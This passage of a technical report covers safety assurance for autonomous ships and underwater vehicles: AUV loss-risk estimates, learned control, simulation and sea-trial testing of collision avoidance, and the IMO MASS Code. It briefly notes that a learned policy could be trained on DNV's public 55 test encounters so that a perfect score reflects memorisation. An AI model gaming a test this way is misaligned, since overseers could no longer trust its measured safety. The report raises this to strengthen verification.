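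The Lloyd's Register code requires an AUV to enter a safe state if it deviates from normal operation, and to activate a system that helps people find it. The code lets the designer decide which state is safe. Floating on the surface may be safe in an empty ocean, but it is dangerous in a shipping lane and impossible under ice.

### Under ice

An AUV that drops its ballast under an ice shelf rises until it is pinned against the ice. It cannot communicate by satellite there, and no ship can collect it. Autosub2, a British research AUV, was lost under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica in 2005.

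Under ice, the usual safe action is to return to open water, which requires energy and working navigation. Suppose an AUV has enough energy for 12 hours at 1.5 m/s through the water, and a current of 0.3 m/s carries it further under the ice. If it turns back after using half its energy, it is 38.9 km from open water. Against the current it covers only 25.9 km in the remaining six hours, so it stops 13 km short. To reach open water, it would have to turn back after 4.8 hours at the latest, which leaves no energy in reserve.

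### Estimating the risk of losing a vehicle

Too few AUVs have been lost under ice to give a reliable loss rate, so engineers estimate one from faults that vehicles have survived. In *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, Griffiths and Trembanis developed a formal way of asking experts how dangerous each fault would have been in different environments. For example, a steering fault that is minor in open water may cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf.

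The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton used this approach before sending Autosub3, the successor to Autosub2, under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. The analysis had three main steps:

1. Engineers listed more than 60 faults and incidents from Autosub3's history, with the distance travelled on each mission.
2. Outside experts estimated the probability that each fault would lead to loss in open water, coastal water, sea ice or under an ice shelf.
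3. A statistical method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, combined these judgements into a probability of surviving a given distance.

The estimator normally counts actual losses. If 20 missions reach 10 km and one vehicle is lost there, it multiplies the survival probability by 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Here a fault counts as a fraction of a loss, equal to the probability experts give that the fault would cause a loss. If that probability is 30%, the multiplier is 1 − 0.3/20, or 0.985.

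The team estimated the risk for four versions of the campaign. The figures assumed that engineers had cured an earlier motor fault.

| Planned missions | Estimated probability of loss |
|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice in front of the glacier | 10% |
| Minimum set, plus 30 km of sea ice | 17% |
| Desired set, no sea ice | 20% |
| Desired set, plus 30 km of sea ice | 23% |

The person responsible for Autosub3 accepted all four risks in advance, and the campaign succeeded. However, this success is only weak evidence for the estimates, because the AUV would probably have returned even if the true risk of loss had been 40%. To rule out a risk of 10% or more with 95% confidence, it would have to survive 29 such campaigns in a row.

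Griffiths and Trembanis acknowledge that estimating the probability of loss "is not an exact science". The estimates depend on one vehicle's history and on judgements about accidents that did not happen. They also cannot account for a type of fault that has never occurred. The owner can still use them to see how much risk the extra science would add. With no sea ice, the desired missions doubled the chance of losing the vehicle.

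### Learned control underwater

Recent experiments with learned policies mostly concern how accurately an AUV moves or how well it avoids fixed obstacles. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) trained an AUV to navigate among dense obstacles in HoloOcean, an underwater simulator. Its safety reward uses a barrier function that is positive as long as the AUV stays more than 1 m from every obstacle. From this reward, a network called the safety critic learns to score each possible action, and these scores restrict the policy while the AUV learns to reach its goal. In the scenarios examined, actions that avoided a collision scored higher. Because the critic's scores are learned, it could still misjudge an action in other situations.

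Real water adds errors that a simulator may omit, especially in drag and buoyancy. *CORL-AUV* (2026) tested learned policies in a tank and in the field. In the tank, the researchers added 0.907 kg to the vehicle and compared policies trained with three drag models. Only one policy still worked. It completed a U-shaped course in all five trials, but more slowly and with more thrust than without the added mass. Five successes are encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The other policies' failures show why engineers should retest a policy after changing an AUV's payload.

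Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on a quantity such as energy use and keeps increasing the penalty during training for as long as the policy exceeds that limit. *Swimming Under Constraints* (2026) trained one limb of a four-limbed swimming robot this way in a towing tank, aiming to maintain thrust while reducing unwanted lift. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the approach to power use.

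Such methods usually limit only the average of a quantity such as energy use, so a single mission can still exhaust the battery. If nine missions use 90 watt-hours each and a tenth needs 190, the average is 100, but an AUV with a 150 watt-hour battery would run out of power under the ice on the tenth mission.

Accurate steering does not guarantee safety either. In *Hierarchical Topology-Aware Planning and Control of Underwater Vehicle-Manipulator Systems in Confined Environments* (2026), a learned controller reduced the typical depth error on an S-shaped path from 31 cm to 4 cm after six learning trials. That would help an AUV stay clear of the walls in a narrow passage. But the controller does not avoid obstacles, and the paper recommends adding a safety filter or similar supervision before deployment.

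### Guidance for underwater vehicles

The Lloyd's Register code covers craft on and below the surface but excludes tethered underwater vehicles. It requires the owner to state the maximum depth, endurance and means of recovery, and the designer to provide adequate reserves of energy and buoyancy. It sets no figures for these reserves. The designer proposes a solution, and independent verifiers check it. According to Lloyd's Register's *The critical role of assurance in future navies*, the society is using the code to certify Herne, an extra-large AUV from the defence company BAE Systems.

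The American Bureau of Shipping's *Rules for Building and Classing Underwater Vehicles, Systems and Hyperbaric Facilities* (2024) sorts autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) by diameter. Those up to 21 inches (53 cm) can get a design assessment or a type approval, which also covers manufacturing. They need no periodic surveys afterwards. For larger AUVs, the options range from an independent design review to full classification.

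Diameter is a reasonable guide to how much damage an AUV could do to a ship, but not to how likely it is to surface under one. A 20-inch AUV that works under a shipping lane qualifies for the simpler route, while a 22-inch one in empty ocean does not. UNSW describes a proposal by the researcher Daiana Seabra Venancio to classify AUVs by function and level of autonomy instead. This would distinguish better between missions, but an AUV might need to be reclassified when its software or task changed.

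Other guidance concerns how companies operate AUVs. The *AUV audit guidance document* (2021) from IMCA, a trade association of marine contractors, sets out a common process for auditing the vehicles and their support systems, including the competence of the people involved. ISO's standard on AUV risk and reliability, *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2025), had reached its final draft by the end of 2025.

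## What simulation and sea trials can show

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether a system built to that specification is fit for its actual use. Software can pass every test of the crossing formula, with its 420-second horizon, and still fail validation because ships in the waters where it operates need it to act earlier. The simulator also needs validation, because its results apply at sea only if the simulated ship turns, drifts and detects other vessels much as the real one does.

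Scenario coverage is the share of relevant encounters that the tests represent. Suppose engineers describe each other ship by its bearing, its speed and the time to its closest point of approach, and try ten values of each. One other ship gives 1,000 encounters, but three give a billion. Engineers therefore have to choose which encounters to run, and what the results can show depends on that choice.

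| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of encounters | Does the software handle basic situations, and does it still do so after an update? |
| Encounters sampled from recorded traffic | How often does it fail in traffic like this? |
| Adaptive search | Is there an encounter within this range in which it fails? |
| Real vessel among simulated ships | Does the software still work when it controls a real hull? |
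| Sea trial | Do the sensors, software, hull and people work together in these conditions? |
| Early service with extra crew | What did the other tests leave out? |

### Fixed sets of encounters

The best-known set, from a 1987 thesis by Imazu, has 22 encounters with one to three other ships. Patil and colleagues still used encounters from it to test their planner in 2026. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, describe two weaknesses. Each ship has one fixed position, course and speed, although a small change in any of them can completely change what the software does. And when there are several other ships, they would all hit own ship at the same place and time, which is unlikely at sea. The three-ship crossing used in earlier sections has the same flaw.

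In 2023, researchers at DNV, a Norwegian classification society, published a set of 55 encounters based on past traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the rules interact. The set uses five types of encounter: head-on, crossing as the give-way vessel, crossing as the stand-on vessel, overtaking and being overtaken. These give 5 ways to meet one other ship, 15 combinations for two ships and 35 for three, for a total of 55.

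The other ships in this set arrive at different times. In one encounter, own ship would collide with a ship from starboard after 10 minutes and with an oncoming ship after 20. By the English judges' figure of 12 minutes, own ship should already have given way to the first ship when the test begins.

DNV intends the set for quick pre-screening. Software that fails any encounter must be updated and retested on the set. All the ships are power-driven and start on an exact collision course, so the set does not test whether the software recognises a trawler, or what it does when the predicted passing distance is small but not zero, as it was for Verity and Polesie. The set is also public, so a developer could train a policy on the 55 encounters, and a perfect score might then show only that the policy had learned them.

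DNV also published a traffic generator to produce variations. The user chooses the type of encounter and own ship's course and speed. The program picks a meeting time 10 to 20 minutes ahead and places the other ship somewhere in a circle around own ship's position at that time. It then works backwards to the other ship's starting point. It discards the result if the encounter is of the wrong type or the other ship's path crosses land.

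### Encounters from recorded traffic

AIS records show which encounters occur in a stretch of water and how often. But they omit many small craft, and a ship replayed from them cannot respond to own ship.

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) uses simulated ships that follow the rules instead of replayed ones. In a head-on meeting, for example, the simulated ship turns about 46 degrees to starboard, sails parallel to its original line until the other ship is well behind it, and then returns to its route. The researchers tested the model on the 49 recorded encounters that Krasowski and Althoff had used and on 2,000 constructed ones. They ran the constructed encounters twice, once with a ship that did not react and once with both ships following the model. Simulated ships that follow the rules make a test more realistic only where real crews do the same. Serinah and Apache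 both held on for too long, and a test with only rule-following ships would miss this behaviour.

Most recorded encounters are uneventful, so engineers also build harder ones. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) builds its scenarios from real collisions. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* samples encounters using a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a range more evenly than random numbers do. It then uses fixed rules to pick out the hazardous encounters. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) compares recorded and synthetic encounters for relevance, diversity and completeness.

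Testing the software only in hazardous encounters reveals more failures per run than testing it in ordinary traffic, but the failure rate in those tests is not the rate at sea. Suppose the software fails in 5% of hazardous encounters and in no others. If one encounter in 200 at sea is hazardous, the software will fail in one encounter in 4,000. Engineers need traffic records to estimate how often hazardous encounters occur, even if they constructed all the test encounters themselves.

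### Adaptive search

Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next test. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) expresses the requirements as temporal-logic formulas and scores each test by its robustness margin. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between known results, then estimates the score of every untested encounter, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the nearest test.

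The method works as follows:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as the other ship's bearing and speed, and a range for each.
2. Simulate a few encounters and calculate the robustness of each.
3. Fit the Gaussian process, which gives an expected score m and a standard deviation s for every untested encounter.
4. Simulate an encounter where the expected score is low or the uncertainty is high. One common rule picks the lowest value of m − 2s.
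5. If the result is negative, stop and report the failure.
6. Otherwise, add the result to the model. Stop if the model is confident enough that the score is positive across the whole range, or else return to step 3.

Suppose encounter A has an expected score m of 0.4 and a standard deviation s of 0.05, while encounter B has an expected score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Then m − 2s is 0.3 for A and −0.2 for B. The software tests B next because much less is known about it, even though its expected score is better.

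Torben and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. In some cases the method covered the chosen range in a feasible time, and in others it found failures that would have been hard to detect by hand or by brute force.

The confidence in step 6 depends on the model's assumption that similar encounters have similar scores. Software that classifies encounters with sharp cut-offs can violate this assumption. In Krasowski and Althoff's definitions, for example, a ship 4 degrees off the bow can fall between "head-on" and "crossing", so that neither duty applies. Tests at 2 and 6 degrees could both pass, and the model might predict a comfortable pass at 4 degrees. A learned policy's behaviour can also change abruptly, at points that no engineer chose. The search also covers only the parameters in step 1, so if those are bearing and speed, it will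 not find a failure that occurs only in fog or with a third ship.

### How two scores can disagree

Software has to judge simulated manoeuvres, because nobody can watch thousands of tracks. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, for example, averages twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, with triple weight for the smallest distance between the vessels and double weight for not crossing ahead. The average can separate runs that a test of distance alone would rate almost the same. In one crossing, own ship changed course and speed several times before it passed 1.89 nautical miles from the other vessel, and it scored 0.74. In another, it made a single clear turn, passed at 1.97 nautical miles and scored 0.99.

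An average can also hide a failure. A zero on a few measures, including distance and crossing ahead, fails the whole run, but a zero on any other measure only lowers the average. The weights add up to 15, so a ship that scores zero on one of these other measures with a weight of 1 and full marks on the rest gets 14/15, or 0.93. If a temporal-logic formula joined the same measures with "and", the overall score would be the lowest individual score, and the ship would fail.

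Schemes can also differ on when a duty applies. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) score compliance from −1 to 1, and a negative score is a violation. In their example settings, the stand-on vessel must hold its course until seven minutes before the collision. It may then manoeuvre, and must do so from five minutes before. In Krasowski and Althoff's formulas, by contrast, the stand-on duty begins at seven minutes.

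The table shows how both apply to the stand-on vessel in the worked crossing. Suppose that vessel turns 30 degrees to starboard because own ship has not given way.

| When it turns | Pedersen and colleagues (2025) | Krasowski and Althoff | English judges' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes before the collision | Violation | No duty yet | May be allowed |
| 6 minutes before | Allowed | Violation | May be allowed |

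Each turn passes under one of the two schemes and fails under the other. A developer could therefore report full compliance under one scheme for software that always fails under the other.

Pedersen and colleagues also score a three-ship encounter. Own ship meets one ship head-on and must stand on for another crossing from port, and neither of the others gives way. A plain starboard turn takes own ship close behind the crossing ship and scores −1.0 on Rule 17. Turning through a full circle and then to starboard scores +1.0, even though own ship is the stand-on vessel. The circle also lowers the Rule 8 score towards the oncoming ship from 1.00 to 0.40, which is still a pass. The score mainly reflects the distances between the ships and does not measure whether the oncoming crew could tell what a ship circling ahead of them would do next.

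Small changes to a time limit can also change the measured compliance rate. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* reports that a simulated tanker's compliance rose from 85% to 92% when it had 15 more seconds for the manoeuvre. The tanker turns at most 0.45 degrees per second, so it needs about 45 seconds for a 20-degree turn, while the container ship in the same study needs about 12. If both ships have the same time limit, their compliance rates partly measure how fast they can turn.

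*Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) acknowledges that its parameters and weights reflect its authors' reading of the rules. In *A structured metric approach to compare marine collision avoidance algorithms*, Zaccone, Donnarumma and Martelli (2024) use their metrics to support a person's judgment of compliance, not to replace it. When several vessels meet, their duties can conflict, and Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov argue in *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation* that strict compliance then becomes too subjective to measure. They propose measuring good seamanship instead, though someone still has to choose the measures.

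A practical safeguard is to set the scoring scheme and pass mark before the tests. Pedersen and colleagues build on older schemes by Woerner and by Hagen, neither of which defined an acceptable score.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the software fails in a proportion p of encounters. The chance that it passes n independent encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

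(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

In Krasowski and Althoff's tests, the filtered policy had no collisions in 49 recorded encounters and none in 600 constructed ones. The 95% upper bound on its collision rate is therefore about 6% for the recorded encounters and 0.5% for the constructed ones. If either rate were above its bound, a clean run of that length would have happened less than 5% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, software has to pass about 300,000 encounters without a failure, or about 474,000 if it fails once.

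Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 encounters is not especially low. A fleet of 100 ships, each with ten encounters a day, would have 365,000 encounters and three or four failures a year. One of those ships would need 82 years to have 300,000 encounters. If each encounter lasted 20 minutes, 100 copies of a simulator running 100 times faster than real time could simulate that many in about ten hours.

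However, the formula assumes that encounters are independent and drawn from the same mix that the ship will meet in service. Test encounters are seldom independent. Krasowski and Althoff's ten trained policies made 490 voyages through the recorded traffic, but the voyages covered only 49 different encounters. If engineers create 10,000 tests by slightly varying 100 encounters, and the variants nearly always pass or fail together, they have about 100 independent results, which give a bound of 3% rather than 0.03%.

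The second condition fails when the simulator omits something, such as radar clutter or a crew that misreads the rules. Pedersen and colleagues argued in 2023 that sea trials and early service reveal the failures that common situations trigger, while those triggered by rare situations may appear only after 10, 100 or even 1,000 years of operation. Software updates add to the problem, because the earlier record of failure-free operation belongs to a different version. Repeating the old tests shows that the new version still passes them, but not that it has no new faults elsewhere.

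Adaptive search picks encounters that look dangerous or unfamiliar, and it can find a failure in far fewer runs than random sampling. These encounters are not a random sample, so the 3/n formula does not apply to them. Engineers can search first, correct the failures they find, and then estimate the failure rate on new random encounters.

A formal proof covers every encounter that satisfies its premises, including those that nobody simulated, so testing can focus on whether the premises hold. For example, if a proof assumes that no other ship exceeds 10 m/s, a month of AIS records from the operating area will show how often ships exceed that speed.

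*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, 2024) applies contract-based design to the collision avoidance of an autonomous ferry. Each component has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. For example, a tracker might guarantee positions accurate to 20 m in clear weather, and the planner might guarantee a safe distance on the assumption that positions are that accurate. Simulations provide evidence that each component meets its contract. If a later trial finds errors of 40 m in clear weather, engineers know which part of the safety argument no longer holds.

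### The MARIN campaign

MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, has built a simulation testbed for comparing collision-avoidance systems. According to MARIN's notice *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), defence agencies in Singapore and the Netherlands commissioned the 18-month project. Experienced seafarers and AIS data from two sea areas guided the choice of encounters. MARIN scored two systems on safety, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance, and examined whether the scores were specific and explainable enough to be useful. The notice does not give the scores. MARIN describes the testbed as a proof of concept and a step towards certification.

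Robosys Automation was one of the developers that took part. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that MARIN ran the company's navigation software through the 55 DNV encounters. Further tests included dense AIS-derived traffic, fishing vessels, coastal navigation and randomly generated encounters. The article, which reads like a company announcement, says that MARIN obtained performance scores but does not publish them, so it is unclear how many encounters the software passed.

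An independent institute ran these tests, which makes them more credible than a developer's own. But "validates" in the headline is too strong. The article says the testbed will be able to validate systems "once mature", and DNV designed the 55 encounters only to check basic functions.

### Trials at sea

A real vessel can also sail among simulated ships, so that a failure endangers nobody. Bokern and Steidel, of the German Aerospace Center, tested a collision-avoidance function this way and found limitations in it. Cui and colleagues also used virtual obstacles in their sea trials. Such tests include real wind, waves and momentum, but they do not show whether the cameras would detect a real boat.

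Developers themselves reported the results of the best-known trials on large ships. In early 2022, the 95-metre container ship Suzaku made a round trip of about 790 km between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. The voyage was part of MEGURI2040, a Japanese crewless-ship programme supported by the Nippon Foundation. A crew stayed aboard, and staff ashore monitored the ship. The developers reported that software was in control for about 99% of the 40-hour voyage and carried out 107 avoidance manoeuvres without intervention.

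If those 107 manoeuvres were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of intervention would be about 2.8% per manoeuvre. But the remaining 1% of the voyage is about 24 minutes, and if the crew took over then because traffic had become difficult, the 107 manoeuvres don't include the hardest encounters.

Later in 2022 the South Korean company Avikus reported that its software had steered the gas carrier Prism Courage, with a crew aboard, for about 10,000 km of a voyage from Texas to South Korea and had avoided about 100 collisions. That is one for every 100 km, compared with one manoeuvre for every 7 km on Suzaku. Prism Courage sailed more than ten times as far under software control but avoided ships about as many times, so distance is a poor measure of how thoroughly a trial tests collision avoidance. The two counts may also not be comparable, since an "avoided collision" could be any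 course change for another ship.

China's Zhi Fei, a 117-metre container ship that entered service at Qingdao in 2022, can sail under crew control, under remote control or autonomously. Its number of completed voyages is therefore weak evidence about its software unless the operator also reports the hours and encounters in each mode.

Pedersen and colleagues reported in 2023 that the small ferry milliAmpere2 in Trondheim, Norway, relied on a safety operator, as did similar ferries in Stockholm and Aalborg. Also in Norway, the larger container ship Yara Birkeland and two barges for the grocery company Asko were to have autonomous functions under remote operation and monitoring.

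A trial with a safety operator tests the software and the operator together. If the operator takes over ten times in 1,000 encounters and no collision occurs, the upper bound of 0.3% on the collision rate applies only with an operator present. Without the operator, the collision rate in that sample could have been anywhere from zero, if every takeover was merely cautious, to 1%, if every takeover prevented a collision. Engineers can narrow this range by reconstructing each of the ten encounters in a simulator and letting the software continue, although the result then depends on how the simulated crew of the other ship responds.

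## The MASS Code and classification society requirements

Before an autonomous ship can enter service, someone with legal authority must accept its test results. For a cargo ship on international voyages, that authority is the flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, and flag states have had it as a common text to work from since 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, so its provisions state what ships and governments "should" do.

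### Who approves the ship

IMO writes the code but does not approve individual ships. The developer or owner applies to "the Administration". The code does not define this term, so the definition in SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, applies, and there it means the government of the flag state. That government either issues the MASS Safety Certificate itself or authorises a recognised organisation, usually a classification society, to do so.

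A remote operations centre on shore needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that the ship's flag state issues the certificate, wherever the centre is. A centre that operates ships under three flags therefore needs certificates from three governments, and each has to approve the centre's plan for dividing watches among the ships.

Coastal states have no formal part in the approval, but they have some control over which autonomous ships enter their waters. The resolution adopting the code urges governments to facilitate the ships' operation if they are satisfied that the ships comply, and lets them add measures within their own jurisdiction. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, one state reiterated its right to regulate the ships' entry.

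Foreign ships normally have a right of innocent passage through a territorial sea. Friedman (2026) warns in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that an autonomous ship might lose this right by accident, for example if its systems gathered information that threatened the coastal state's security. This concern is practical because a ship that uses cameras as its lookout films the coast all the time.

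Delegates also disagreed about sea trials. Some were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue the provisional certificate that lets a ship operate during testing. Under the adopted text, the Administration, meaning the flag state, issues the certificate and specifies the period and area of testing. The provision does not mention the coastal state, even though the test area may lie off its shore.

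### Ships inside and outside the code

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) or more. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It also excludes passenger ships and ships on purely domestic voyages, unless their own government extends the code to them.

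These limits exclude most of the vessels that have tested autonomous steering. The Trondheim ferries carry passengers, the container ship Suzaku sailed between two Japanese bays, and the boat used to test Cui and colleagues' learned policy weighs 17 tons. The committee invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships "as far as practicable", but national rules matter more for these ships. The United Kingdom's Workboat Code, for example, has had an annex on remotely operated uncrewed vessels since 2023.

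Naval craft also need national approval. BMT's *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems* describes a COLREGs guide from the Naval Authority Group, which certifies ships for the UK Ministry of Defence. The guide is for developers, owners and operators of autonomous craft and uses first principles to identify the functions a compliant system needs.

The MASS Code applies to a function on a large cargo ship only when autonomous or remote technology supplements or replaces work the crew would otherwise do, and the flag state decides that the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for it. Extensive automation alone does not bring a ship under the code, and the code covers only the functions that meet both conditions. A fully crewed ship whose software avoids collisions can therefore need a MASS certificate for navigation only.

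### Navigation goals and the COLREGs

Parts I and II of the code are prescriptive, while Part III is goal-based. Each chapter in Part III sets a goal, the functional requirements for reaching it and, in many cases, the performance IMO expects. The levels for collision avoidance are as follows.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Safe navigation |
| Requirement for the ship | Comply with the COLREGs and the navigation rules in SOLAS |
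| Requirement for the navigation system | Have a means of acting in accordance with the COLREGs to prevent collisions |
| Expected performance 1 | Decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits |
| Expected performance 2 | The action rests on an assessment of the risk and of what is needed to avoid it |
| Expected performance 3 | The action does not create another situation with an intolerable risk |

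The COLREGs therefore apply unchanged, and under the code an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ones. For now, this rules out proposals to give uncrewed vessels their own place in the Rule 18 ranking.

The code adds no numbers either. "Timely" is no more definite than "ample time" in Rule 8. In the worked crossing, Krasowski and Althoff's formula lets own ship wait until about five minutes before the collision, whereas English judges expect action at about 12 minutes. A developer could call either timely, and the flag state would have to decide. IMO defines "intolerable risk" circularly, as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

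The code also leaves the dispute over Rule 5 open. Under the code, the navigation system should continuously monitor all the information necessary for safe navigation, but it does not specify whether cameras and microphones count as a lookout "by sight and hearing". A flag state can record authorised deviations from other rules in the documents attached to the certificate. However, the COLREGs let governments relax the requirements for a specially built vessel only for matters such as lights, shapes and sound-signalling equipment. A flag state that accepts cameras as a lookout is therefore interpreting Rule 5, not granting an exemption from it, and a court in another country could interpret the rule differently after a collision.

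### The master and the override

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for it even while software steers. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at a time. The master in charge is therefore the "master" in Rule 2 of the COLREGs, even when nobody is aboard. The chapter on manning does not set a maximum number of ships per master.

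The master must approve the voyage plan and any change to it. An avoidance manoeuvre is not a new plan, but the system should stay within a set distance of the route and alert the master if circumstances require it to leave the plan. In the worked crossing, own ship's 30-degree turn takes it nearly 1,200 m off its original track by the closest point of approach. A 500 m limit would therefore trigger an alert during an ordinary give-way turn, while with a 2,000 m limit the master might learn too late about a ship that was off course for some other reason.

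The override should be simple to use and independent of the system it controls, and it should give the person control immediately. The joystick in Christensen and colleagues' harbour trials would probably not meet the last condition, because it took over from the software gradually.

Under the code, crew and remote operators should also "always be able and prepared" to take over an autonomous function without risk to the outcome. They should first have "ample time" to understand the situation. IMO has thus reused one of the least definite phrases in the COLREGs for the handover from software to people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, no participant watching three ferries took over within 20 seconds when there was no warning. An operator in that position would not meet the provision, however good the override was.

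Friedman, who worked from the last draft, thinks this oversight contradicts the idea of an autonomous ship and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted definitions partly resolve the contradiction. A function counts as autonomous if its designers have verified that it can determine actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", so a person can supervise it and step in when those conditions end. But if operators must always be ready to take over, the owner saves little labour, which weakens the main commercial reason for autonomy.

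### Operating limits and fallback

The adopted text keeps the 2024 draft's scheme of operational design domains (ODDs), an operational envelope and fallback states. If a ship also exceeds the limits of its fallback state, it activates a contingency plan.

The envelope should include limits on traffic, such as the code's example of a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Engineers could use these limits to turn the premises of a proof into operating conditions. Krasowski and Althoff's proof covers only one other ship, so the limit for their filter would be one. If a second ship came within six miles, heading straight towards own ship at 10 m/s while own ship travelled towards it at 7 m/s, the two would meet in about 11 minutes. The fallback would have to deal with both other ships in that time. On a busy route, own ship would spend most of the voyage in fallback.

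An autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. This is hard for a neural network, as the diver-down flag example showed.

IMO expects the designer to define the fallback response in advance, make it testable and show that it does not endanger other ships. If the risk assessment shows that it is needed, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at all times. A design that could only stop would not meet these expectations in the crossing where both ships are autonomous and the other stops in own ship's path.

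The code does not use these terms entirely consistently. The chapter on system design describes operating "at a reduced performance level" as a fallback state, but under the code's definitions that would usually be a degraded state, in which the ship may continue its voyage. A developer and a flag state should agree on what the terms mean before they write the test plan.

### What the code requires of software

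In its announcement, IMO (2026) described the code as supporting "AI-enabled" ships, but the chapter on software does not mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. The code is meant to be technology-neutral. Both a learned policy and Patil and colleagues' planner, which has no learned component, could count as autonomous under it. The standards listed in the chapter's footnotes cover software quality, functional safety and navigation equipment, and none of their titles refers to machine learning.

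Several of the principles still affect learned components:

- Software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes", and its data sources should be open to audit.
- Developers and operators should test its effectiveness and robustness throughout its life.
- Its design should prevent "unintended bias", a term that the code does not define.

A strict reading of explainability requires that someone be able to explain each manoeuvre, which is difficult if a neural network chose it. A loose reading requires only that the staff understand how the developers built and trained the system. The text supports the loose reading, since it gives the purpose of explainability as an "appropriate understanding" of the technology by the people concerned.

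The record-keeping rules come closer to the strict reading. The ship should log enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days. The log for a policy without an action filter might hold only the inputs and the chosen command. If there is a filter, the log can also include which encounter rule applied and which manoeuvres the filter permitted. An owner would need that information to prove, under Rule 2, that a departure from the collision regulations was necessary.

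Unintended bias could refer to how a network treats different vessels. For example, AIS records come mostly from large ships, so a policy trained on them may react later to small boats. Developers could test this by running the same crossing with a container ship and with a ten-metre trawler, then comparing when own ship turns.

### Approval and later changes

The approval process has five steps, some of which can overlap:

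1. The developer describes the ship's intended operation and limits in a concept of operations and makes a first assessment of the risks.
2. The flag state reviews a fuller risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and software, and a plan for verification and validation.
3. The developer carries out the plan, which should include faults and unexpected inputs.
4. The developer links the results to the agreed requirements, and the flag state decides on final approval.
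5. The ship operates, with annual, intermediate and renewal surveys.

Simulation can support the third step but should not replace full-scale testing. The code rightly calls for both, because sea trials are too short to establish a low failure rate and a simulator cannot show that the cameras work in real glare.

Software updates are a weak point. The code provides for an additional survey after a major modification, such as an update that may affect the software's "compatibility, security and stability". The risk assessment must be repeated if a change alters the concept of operations.

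A retrained policy could meet neither condition. Suppose a developer raises the reward for arriving on time and retrains the network. The new version has the same inputs and outputs, runs just as reliably and serves the same route, but it may give way less often. The list of examples is open-ended, so a flag state can still require a survey, and the principle of lifelong testing is a reason to do so, but the list does not make a survey automatic after retraining. A policy that kept learning at sea would be an even harder case, because it would no longer be the version the flag state had approved.

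The code gives the example of a remote operations centre approved for operators who control one ship each. The flag state may need to review that approval before the centre adds a second ship.

### What classification societies add

Classification societies check ships against the code on behalf of flag states and also publish their own rules. A ship that meets a set of those rules can receive a class notation, which shows insurers and charterers what the society has checked.

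DNV's AROS notations have been available since January 2025. They cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety functions, and distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. DNV also has a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships. Its 2023 recommended practice for AI-enabled systems treats assurance as supporting specific claims with evidence.

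The American Bureau of Shipping has separate notations for autonomous and remotely controlled functions. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), by its vice president for technology, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore. Bureau Veritas and the Japanese society ClassNK both had guidelines for autonomous ships by 2020, built around risk assessment. Lloyd's Register's 2017 code applies to small and underwater craft that the MASS Code leaves out.

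A class notation shows which functions are autonomous and who supervises them, but not how often a learned policy obeys Rule 15. To find that out, an owner has to agree with the classification society on what training and test data the developer will hand over, whether retraining requires a new approval, and what result counts as a pass. DNV's 55 published encounters have a definite pass mark, but it applies only to pre-screening.

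The certificates give little information on this point. During the drafting, China proposed that they show that the ship and its remote centre had been through a structured approval process, a proposal quoted in *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). The adopted certificate for a remote centre attests that inspections and tests were satisfactory but does not mention that process. A port inspector who wants to know what the tests were would need the underlying reports.

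### An assurance case for giving way in crossings

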